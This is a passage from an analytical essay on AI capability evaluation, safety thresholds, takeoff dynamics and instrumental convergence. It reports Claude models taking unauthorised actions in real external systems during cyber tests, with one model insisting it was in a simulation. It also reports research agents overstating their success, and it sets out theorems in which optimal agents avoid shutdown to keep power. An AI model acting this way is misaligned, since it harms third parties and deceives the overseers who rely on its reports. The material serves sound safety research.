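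Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo, base their "playbook" for preventing loss of control over AI almost entirely on the system's surroundings. They call capabilities and propensities (what a system tends to do) intrinsic factors, and set them aside for now because researchers disagree about which ones would lead to loss of control, which smaller abilities make them up, and at what level they become dangerous. They focus instead on three extrinsic factors: deployment context, affordances and permissions. A system that transcribes old documents for an army, for example, has a different deployment context from one that picks targets. Permissions are what the developer authorises a system to do with its affordances. A system with access to a social media site may be allowed to read posts but not publish them.

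This advice is practical, since a company can withhold an email account today without waiting for a theory of capability. The intrinsic factors still matter, as Stix and colleagues recognise. They expect that more advanced systems may persuade people to grant them more access, or get round the restrictions in ways nobody has foreseen. Anyone who relies on restrictions is therefore assuming that the system's abilities are limited. Restricting a system's access also usually reduces the amount of useful work it can do.

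### The same model with twenty times the budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much results depend on the computing budget, counted in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports results on its suite of short cybersecurity tasks as time horizons at an 80 per cent success rate. The best current models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and the same models, unchanged, had a horizon of about 14 hours with 50 million.

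A model with a low token budget fails the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens a task needs rises roughly in proportion to the time it takes a skilled person. An hour's work takes a model millions of tokens, and a week's work takes billions. One of AISI's simulated networks would take an expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model broke in with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model, including those able to break in with more.

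If each attempt at a week-long task uses a billion tokens, it would take 128 billion tokens to run the 128 failed attempts needed to put a model's chance of success below about 2.3 per cent. That covers only one task, with one prompt and one set of tools. As models become able to do longer tasks, it takes more tokens to show that there is something they can't do.

The budget also affects comparisons over time, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimated trend was about 60 per cent steeper with the larger budget. A difference of that size would shorten a doubling time of eight months to five.

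AISI says it uses the lower limit in some tests because models otherwise succeed so often on these tasks that no time horizon can be calculated, and because a common limit lets testers compare models on equal terms. Harding and Sharadin instead recommend comparing models under the conditions that suit each one best. A shared limit is reasonable for ranking models or following a trend, but a regulator who wants to know the worst that a model could do needs the result from the conditions in which it performs best.

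More computing doesn't help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI found the largest gains on tasks where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. It now plots success against budget, and treats the last score as a lower bound if the curve is still rising when the test ends. A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, though only for the tools and prompts in that test. Changing the software around a model can matter as much as changing the budget, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

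### Novices in a laboratory

For biological weapons, the environment includes a person and a laboratory. Most fears about misuse concern what a user can do with a model's help. Harding and Sharadin separate this from what the model itself can do, and leave questions about users for other work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, directly tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use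 the internet without language models, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). At growing cells, 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further on average, and their completion rate was higher for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

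Written tests had suggested a much bigger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and computer exercises from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Their average score on one test of practical virology rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

Part of the gap comes from the manual skills that laboratory work requires. Keeping a sample sterile takes practice, and participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including any single model. Another part comes from elicitation, which was done by the user instead of a tester. The novices got usable instructions for growing cells, but struggled to get correct answers when a task required the model to analyse genetic sequences and recommend particular materials. An expert with the same models might have asked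 better questions or noticed the wrong answers.

The trial is good evidence that a model's score on written questions doesn't translate directly into a beginner's success in the lab, but weak evidence that models give no help. So few people finished that the result for the core tasks is compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models tested are also more than a year old. A regulator could use the study to decide how to test current models, but not to conclude that they are safe.

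### What crosses a threshold

Developers' safety frameworks tie precautions to thresholds. One way to test whether a threshold describes the model or its deployment is to imagine two identical copies of the model used by different people. If one copy could be over the threshold and the other under it, the threshold depends on the deployment.

OpenAI's threshold for critical cyber capability comes closest to describing the model alone. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also crosses it by being able to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Two copies of a model would get the same verdict on the same day, but the verdict could change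 from year to year because a model that can defeat this year's defences may not be able to defeat next year's.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI considers deployment at a second stage, when it judges how likely severe harm is in that context with its safeguards in place. It may not deploy a model with High capability until the safeguards are good enough. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. This is sensible, because a model is in effect already deployed once its developer's own staff and software use it, and someone could steal it.

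In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and paused internal work with it that didn't meet stricter security rules. "Cannot rule out" is the right standard if no tester can establish the upper limit of what a model can do. Requiring proof of the capability would reward developers for poor elicitation, whereas this standard gives them a reason to test thoroughly. Its drawback is that, read strictly, nobody could ever rule out any capability, so someone still has to judge when the testers have tried hard enough.

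Anthropic has moved further towards basing its thresholds on how a model is deployed. The test in its 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* was whether "the model's capabilities" were far enough below a set of Capability Thresholds. Version 3.4 of the policy (2026) lists thresholds in a column headed "Capability or usage threshold", and the entries mix the two.

The threshold for known chemical and biological weapons concerns systems that can significantly help people with a basic technical background. It describes a relation between a model and a kind of user, which is what the laboratory trial measured. The threshold for new weapons asks whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of a few world-leading specialists. For this threshold, Anthropic suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. A fixed baseline is useful because each new model would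 seem to add little if it were compared with whatever was already available, even if the whole series had made the weapons much easier to develop.

Anthropic's threshold for sabotage by AI applies to systems that are "highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets" and that have at least a moderate capacity to act independently and deceptively. Identical copies of a model can therefore differ in whether they meet it. A copy that helps train its successors inside an AI company may cross the threshold, while one that answers questions about recipes doesn't.

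For automated research, a model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Suppose the staff cost $1 billion a year and the model would need $8 billion worth of computing to do the same work. If the price of computing halved, the same model would cross the threshold. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation was probably the cause. That pace is a property of the whole industry, and testing a model before anyone has used it can at best help to predict it.

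Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had a threshold that depended even more on use. As Stix and colleagues quote it, a model reaches the first level for accelerating AI research when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster as a result. An identical model that had not been used this way would not reach that level. This threshold is easy to check afterwards, but it can't serve as a warning because a model reaches it only once progress has sped up.

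The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This ability belongs to people, who may lose it because the model has become more capable or because they have given it sole control of a power station. Stix and colleagues point out that, read literally, the definition would cover small mishaps that have already happened, such as an AI agent buying something without asking. They think the code means something more serious, because it counts loss of control among the systemic risks, which must have a significant impact on the European market.

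The boundary between a model and its surroundings also has legal consequences, because the EU's AI Act gives model providers and system providers different duties. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed definitions in hundreds of papers and dozens of official documents and found no clear line between models and systems. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface. They also describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of a chatbot app for producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because it found that the components they had added brought out the obscene output.

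It would be a mistake to define these thresholds by the model alone. Whether beginners can make a weapon, or whether a saboteur has something to sabotage, also depends on other things, and a threshold that ignored them would not measure the danger. But a developer who uses a threshold that includes them has to keep checking after release. For example, if a threshold depends on what the model can access, a test result from March is little evidence of whether the model meets it in June, after customers have connected the model to their payment systems.

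### Tests that reached the real internet

The surroundings also determine whether a test is safe to run. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models were running without the safeguards Anthropic includes in its released products.

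In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, the models had contextual capabilities that the testers didn't know about. In a sealed environment, the same actions would have been just part of the exercise. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It also found that the classifiers it supplies with one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely.

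The open connection doesn't fully explain the incidents, because models that had one behaved differently from one another. An internal research model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real, though in most reruns it carried on. Claude Mythos 5 kept saying that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic reran parts of that test with edited evidence, the model stopped only if the evidence was unambiguous. In July Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to faulty test environments, but by September it also blamed the models for biased reasoning and recklessness.

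Anthropic then built a simulated copy of the situation. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. The difference suggests that the newer models are safer in that environment. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about predicting what they would do on the real internet. Even a realistic copy can differ from the original in a way that affects what the model chooses to do.

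Testers therefore face a conflict between finding the most a model can do and limiting the harm from accidents. For the first aim, they should switch off the model's safeguards, give it good tools and let it work for a long time, but an accident would do the most harm under those conditions. OpenAI responded to Astra's results with isolated test environments and tighter limits on network and tool access. These measures make accidents less likely but may also hide some of what the model can do. By contrast, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a test, and that the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

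## Takeoff arguments: does rising capability feed back on itself?

AI systems now help make their successors, which is why Anthropic's threshold for automated research refers to the pace of AI progress. If better systems are also better at this work, each generation could speed up the next. A takeoff is a period in which this happens. Its speed may depend as much on the staff, chips and experiments in AI laboratories as on the AI itself, though writers on the subject usually describe a takeoff as a rise in intelligence.

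### From Good to Chalmers

The statistician I. J. Good set out the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, takes Good to assume that general intelligence is an unambiguous concept and that it applies to machines.

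Good's definition invites this reading, but his argument requires much less. By his definition, an ultraintelligent machine must outperform people at every intellectual activity, while the explosion depends only on its ability to design machines. A system that was superb at AI research and hopeless at diplomacy could start it. Design ability also depends on the machine's surroundings. A machine that designs a better chip needs a factory to make it, and one that invents a better training method needs computers to try it on. So the premise should be that the machine outperforms people at design when both have a stated set of tools, and the conclusion follows only if someone can build and test the results.

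The philosopher David Chalmers made the smaller premise explicit in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). His main argument goes from human-level AI to AI more intelligent than any person, and then to AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The last step assumes that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers then shows that the argument works without a notion of intelligence. It needs some capacity G such that systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems with G. People must be able to create a system with more G than they have, and G must rise together with some ability H that we care about, such as skill in science or strategy.

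Suppose that human researchers can build a system with 10 per cent more G than they have. If the first premise is true, that system can build one with 10 per cent more again, and after 25 rounds G is about 11 times the human level. If each round's gain is instead half the previous one (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), G keeps rising but never gets more than about 21 per cent above the human level.

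None of this requires a single scale of intelligence. G could be skill at designing learning programs, even if a system's other abilities are as separate as Godfrey Thomson supposed. The correlation between G and H matters, though, and the evidence for it comes from models trained to be good at many things. Selecting for research skill alone might weaken the correlation, which Chalmers recognises as a possible obstacle.

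Let G be a system's performance at AI research in a particular laboratory, so that it includes the environment. The first premise then means that better researchers build proportionately better researchers with that laboratory's chips and data, even as the remaining problems get harder. The link from G to H connects performance in the laboratory with performance somewhere else, such as a hospital. Chalmers mostly treats a shortage of resources as a "defeater", something that might stop a system from showing a capacity it has. This works if resources are normally plentiful, but the premise should include them if they normally limit research.

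In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky asks whether a system that uses its extra ability to improve itself gains enough to make a further improvement at least as large. He compares this to the nuclear pile that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction died out when each fission caused slightly fewer than one further fission on average, and grew exponentially when each caused slightly more. His evidence for high returns on this reinvestment includes human evolution, which produced much greater abilities from what he considers a fairly modest series of changes to an ape's brain. The pile is a better analogy for the environment-relative view of capability than for the intrinsic one, because the same uranium was below the threshold with the control rods in and above it with them out.

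### The condition for acceleration

Economists' models of innovation make this question more precise. Let S be software efficiency, which doubles when a program needs half as much computing for the same result. Ratios of S are meaningful in a way that ratios of intelligence may not be, though S is always relative to a task. Suppose that S depends on C, the total amount of research done so far:

S = C^r

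The exponent r, the return to software research, is the number of times S doubles when C doubles. Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling S lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. The next doubling then takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the last. Progress speeds up if this number is below 1, which happens when r is greater than 1.

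| Return to research, r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

With r at 2, the doubling times in the formula shrink so quickly that efficiency becomes infinite after about 20 months. This can't happen, since every program needs some computation, so the formula must fail before then. It is more useful for judging whether progress will speed up at first than for predicting where it will end.

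r is a fact about the research field, because it depends on how many improvements remain and how hard they are to find. It is also very uncertain. In 2025, researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, used a central estimate of about 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes 89 per cent as long as the one before, a much gentler acceleration than in the table's first row. At 0.4, progress soon becomes very slow.

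### Are good ideas getting harder to find?

Thorstad accepts the concept of general intelligence for the sake of argument but objects to the assumptions about growth. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would still take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Many models of an intelligence explosion therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity on a fixed date. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks claims this strong need strong evidence, and warns against extrapolating from a period of rapid growth, as a famous 1960 model did when it predicted that the world's population would become infinite in 2026.

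Thorstad expects a slowdown mainly because researchers make the easiest discoveries first, so later ones take more effort. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Chip research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, lasted only because the industry spent far more on research.

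This is good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but r can be greater than 1 even when they do. In Thorstad's own example, chip capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21.5 times. If maintaining that pace took an eighteenfold increase in research effort, each doubling needed about 14 per cent more research than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 5. If every doubling of chip capacity had also doubled the amount of chip research, each doubling would have taken only 57 per cent as long as the previous one. That didn't happen, because people did most of the research and faster chips didn't increase their number. Software research may have a much lower r than chip research. But we can't settle the question without comparing how fast research productivity falls with how fast the research workforce grows.

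Thorstad also questions what "intelligence" means in such arguments, and this objection is stronger. Some claims imply that machines have become 33 million times as intelligent in fifty years, the increase that 25 doublings of hardware capacity would give. Hardware capacity may well have grown that much, but there is no agreed sense in which a program on the new hardware is 33 million times as intelligent. The model of software efficiency avoids this problem, but it does not predict what a system with a thousand times the efficiency could do in the rest of the world.

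### The ten per cent that stays the same

The model so far assumes that research needs only researchers. Suppose instead that a project takes 100 days, of which people spend 90 thinking and programming and 10 waiting for experiments to finish. If AI does the thinking and programming 100 times faster, the 90 days become 0.9. The experiments still take 10 days, so the project takes 10.9 days and runs about 9 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI would speed it up only 10 times. In general, if a share p of the work runs s times faster and the rest is unchanged, the whole runs faster by a factor of:

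1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This assumes that researchers keep doing the same work in the same proportions. With plenty of cheap thinking available, they could plan experiments more carefully, run smaller ones or stop hopeless ones early. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is zero if labour and computing have to be used in fixed proportions, and higher the more easily one can replace the other. If both inputs start with equal importance, and labour increases 100-fold while computing stays the same, research speeds up by a factor of:

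(½ × 100^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is 1, this formula breaks down, and research speeds up by the square root of the increase in labour.

| Elasticity, σ | Speed-up from 100 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | no limit |
| 2.6 | 36 times | no limit |

Published estimates cover nearly all of this table. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity from about a decade of data on four leading AI companies. Their basic analysis gave a value of about 2.6, but the value was close to zero when they accounted for experiments on the largest models needing more computing as those models grow. The two results imply opposite conclusions about whether a shortage of chips would stop a takeoff, and it is hard to tell which is right from a few companies'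 records. Tom Davidson of Forethought argued in the same year for a value slightly below 1, which would make chips a serious limit only late in the process.

More recent work often assumes an elasticity of 1. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Tadepalli presents the equation as one way to describe the relationship and says the main conclusion does not depend on it, so the exponents are better treated as reasonable assumptions than as a new measurement.

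Even these assumptions greatly change the condition for acceleration. If the number of chips is fixed, doubling software efficiency doubles the AI workforce but multiplies research by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Progress then speeds up only if r is greater than 1/0.55, or about 1.8. With Forethought's central estimate of 1.2, each doubling would take 22 per cent longer than the one before.

One reply is that better software also lets the same chips run more experiments. If they can run twice as many after each doubling, both inputs double and the threshold for r returns to 1. This is plausible for experiments on models of a fixed quality, but less so if researchers have to test their ideas on the largest models available, because those tests use up the compute saved. Whitfill and Wu's two results depend on much the same distinction. The same AI system could therefore start a takeoff in a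 company that can learn from small experiments or keep buying chips, and fail to start one in a company that can do neither.

### Chollet's octopus

François Chollet's 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion contains a better argument than the one from the no-free-lunch theorem. He argues that intelligence is always part of a larger situation, including a body, an environment and a culture, so nobody can increase the intelligence of a "brain in jar" indefinitely. He asks whether a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would even learn to use its eight limbs, or survive more than a few days at the bottom of the ocean. He adds that children who grow up without human company don't develop human intelligence.

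In his reply, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky grants that the part of the human brain that controls movement may be too specialised to control an octopus's body. But he argues that people who had to control an octopus-like robot from a console could use their full ability to learn, as they do when learning to fly planes, or train a program to do it for them. In a sense he concedes Chollet's point, because the console is an easier environment than the sea. The console is still the relevant comparison for AI, since developers can choose the interface through which a system acts and redesign it if it works badly.

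He answers the example of isolated children by arguing that evolution had no reason to prepare the brain for a situation that rarely arose. Human sight also develops badly without light in childhood, but this doesn't mean the ability to see is stored in the light. An engineer could build a system that needs neither the light nor the upbringing. This seems right, but it doesn't settle what else a designed system would need from its surroundings, or how much.

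Chollet's most important example is civilisation. Most of what people can do depends on language, books, tools and other people, and no individual has designed an intelligence greater than their own. He concludes that a single AI couldn't do so either, and that the bottleneck is the slow improvement of civilisation as a whole. Yudkowsky offers Go as a counterexample. Human masters learn from centuries of recorded games and from stronger players. DeepMind's AlphaGo started from a collection of human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none and surpassed it after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky also points out that human civilisation had no outside teacher, and that it matters little whether a system is one agent or a hundred if the whole acts coherently.

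AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can sometimes learn through practice what people learn from their culture. But it practised on a game that uses almost no resources to play and whose rules determine exactly who has won. Some parts of AI research are similar, such as making a program run faster, while others require weeks of training on expensive chips. Chollet is right that what improves is larger than a single brain or model, but so is an AI company. Its models learn from much of what civilisation has written, and it can run thousands of copies of them. Civilisation limits such a company only through what the company can't make or quickly obtain, and the elasticity measures how much these bottlenecks matter.

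### Many skills, and learning without doing

The economist Robin Hanson argued with Yudkowsky about takeoff from 2008 onwards. Hanson thinks that "intelligence" is mostly a summary of many separate mental skills, much as "productivity" is a summary of how well an economy makes many different things, and that no single insight raises all of them. He therefore expects progress to come from many small improvements by many organisations that trade with and learn from one another, so one project is unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world.

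This weakens the idea of an explosion that starts with one clever program in one laboratory, but it weakens Chalmers's argument less. If AI research consists of a thousand skills, a system that is good at most of them can help improve each one in turn, with the remaining skills acting as bottlenecks. Hanson's view also predicts that improvement in research won't automatically carry over to law or surgery, which is where the correlation between abilities matters. The main disagreement is about whether the best improvements raise nearly every skill at once, as Yudkowsky expects, or only a few.

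Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) separates two meanings of intelligence, the ability to learn and the ability to do things. A child learns a great deal before it can do much, and a program can do its job very well without learning as it works. A developer can use one system to train another, then release a fixed copy of the trained system. Drexler expects AI to speed up AI research through many separate services. One might propose new designs, another might test them, and people might decide which to adopt. The development process as a whole would improve itself without any single agent rewriting its own code.

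Drexler's account therefore allows for a fast takeoff but drops the assumption that it has to produce one self-improving agent with its own long-term goals. Developers might still build such agents because they are convenient to work with, so his argument shows only that the acceleration doesn't require them. His distinction also explains part of the gap between G and H. Much better learners would still need data to learn from, and data on how patients respond to a new drug over five years takes five years to collect.

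### When agents get the whole project

AI systems already beat people at many research tasks scored by a fixed metric, such as training a small language model as fast as possible. Two tests from 2026 instead measured whether AI systems can do open-ended research without help.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credit for experiments and full internet access. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would grade conference submissions. The agent did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

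The agent understood the questions and proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. It tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and abandoned its most ambitious aims within ten hours. The AI reviewers it was told to consult found many of the same faults as the human reviewers. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats to its findings when it should have changed the research. It finished both projects with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

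Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the first agent's software probably didn't cause them. But the test covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own way of answering the question, though this would hardly explain ignored page limits or conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence.

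*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training method that worked as well as one from a recent paper. In the paper's method, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The models in the main comparison had never seen the paper. They ran experiments using thousands of dollars of computing time, but their best effort achieved only 15 per cent of the human method's improvement. They also tended to overstate their success. Overstatement is a more serious weakness in research than in mathematics, where a proof checker can reject a false claim at once.

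Both tests are strong evidence that the models involved could not replace a good research team on such projects in that setting. They are weaker evidence about takeoff, because a laboratory doesn't have to hand over whole projects. If a person chooses the question, rejects weak results and decides when to start again, that person supplies much of the judgment the agents lacked. Leading companies also have stronger models than either test used.

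### One laboratory at twice its old pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studies a company in which people and AI work together. A small team examined internal data on models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in the computing used for training does not explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

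The doubling depends on how progress is measured. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the public part of the analysis uses an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose units may not be equal. Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also can't check much of the argument. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

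If AI really has doubled the overall pace of progress, Cotra argues, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing for training. If each normally contributes half and only algorithmic progress speeds up, it has to become three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms contribute two thirds, it has to become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. In a model where labour and computing for experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster.

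Anthropic's staff say informally that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure. Such reports deserve some suspicion, since programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Cotra's calculation, however, depends on the assumed elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, not on the staff's impressions. If the two are poor substitutes, no increase in labour could have tripled algorithmic progress with the same chips, so either the elasticity is higher or something else contributed.

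Tadepalli argues that more computing for experiments contributed a great deal to the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has a reason to buy more chips for them. With exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing, four times as much labour speeds up progress by a factor of about 2.1, and four times as much computing multiplies that by about 1.9. After accounting for these purchases, Tadepalli finds that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50 per cent. One could also credit AI with the extra chips, because the company might not have bought them otherwise. But the need for both inputs matters more for predicting what happens next than how the credit is divided. Tadepalli concludes that this strengthens the case for regulations that restrict computing for research.

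An uplift of about ten times is also compatible with the autonomous agents' failures. In the 100-day project example, AI made the work nine times faster without helping with the last tenth of it. If that tenth is the judgment the agents lacked, a company could get most of the way to a tenfold uplift while people still made all the important decisions. To go much further, it would have to automate those decisions too, or find a way to make fewer of them.

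In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, expect this to happen soon. They infer from METR's report that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave such a speedup a probability of less than 4 per cent. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI that a company would rather have on its own than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

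They reach similar dates by three methods. If recent progress continues at its current rate, they expect such a system by the end of 2027. Extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated also gives late 2027, while extrapolating the uplift reported by its staff gives mid-2028. All three methods rely heavily on data from a single company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The first is the most robust because it doesn't require feedback, but it assumes that research judgment will keep improving along with the abilities that are easier to test.

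Further acceleration depends on whether chips, experiments or human decisions become bottlenecks. METR saw none that would prevent it, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

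## Instrumental convergence: when power serves most goals

The thesis of instrumental convergence holds that agents with very different final goals have a use for many of the same means, such as resources and survival. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". If this is right, the systems produced by a fast takeoff would have a reason to compete with people almost whatever they were for, which makes such a takeoff more worrying.

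The AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed the idea in 2008. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes his argument that "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" would by default have incentives to survive, keep their current goals and amass resources. For example, a system designed to maximize the number of paperclips would predict fewer paperclips if someone destroyed it or changed its goal. Nick Bostrom named the thesis in 2012, and his list of convergent means adds better thinking and better technology. He combines it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent with any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal.

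Bostrom says that attaining certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue those things. He mentions intelligence only in the inference. Money would help a toddler get more toys even if the toddler doesn't know what money is, but only someone who understands money will try to earn it.

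How intelligent an agent must be to pursue a given means to its goals depends on the means and on the agent's surroundings. A chess program doesn't guard its power cable, however well it plays, because it considers only moves on the board. A much weaker planner with a model of the room might. Inferring that an agent will guard its cable therefore requires assuming that it is skilled at planning in an environment that includes the cable, which a high score on a general scale of intelligence doesn't guarantee. Bostrom's 2014 book refers to "situated intelligent agents", and a wiki entry called *Instrumental convergence* includes the surroundings in its definition, counting a strategy as convergent if at least 90 per cent of possible goals seem to favour it, given what we believe about our universe.

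### One ending against three

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the first part of the thesis into theorems. Their environments have finitely many states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state, possibly with some randomness. A goal assigns a reward to every state, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a factor γ, which is less than 1. Turner and colleagues hold the environment fixed, vary the goal, and ask what an agent that always makes the best choice would do.

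They define the power of a state s as how well such an agent could do from there on average over many goals:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over goals R of [V*(s, R) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, R) is the best total reward the agent can expect from s if R is its goal. The formula subtracts the reward for s because the agent is already there and can't change it, and the factor in front turns the total into a reward per step. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average reward there. An agent that can move immediately to the better of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two such numbers averages 2/3. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4.

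An agent might have to choose between shutting down for good and staying on. If it stays on, it can spend the rest of its time sorting parcels, counting cars or calculating digits of π. The agent is patient, so only the final outcome matters. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be best for its goal, staying on is the right choice for 3/4 of goals. If staying on offered 99 possible outcomes instead of three, it would be right for 99 per cent.

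Turner and colleagues take any one goal and compare all the goals that result from rearranging its rewards among the states, so they don't need to assume that all goals are equally likely. If a goal gives the four endings rewards of 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, there are 24 ways to arrange these numbers. Eighteen of them put the 1 on an ending that requires staying on, and six put it on shutting down.

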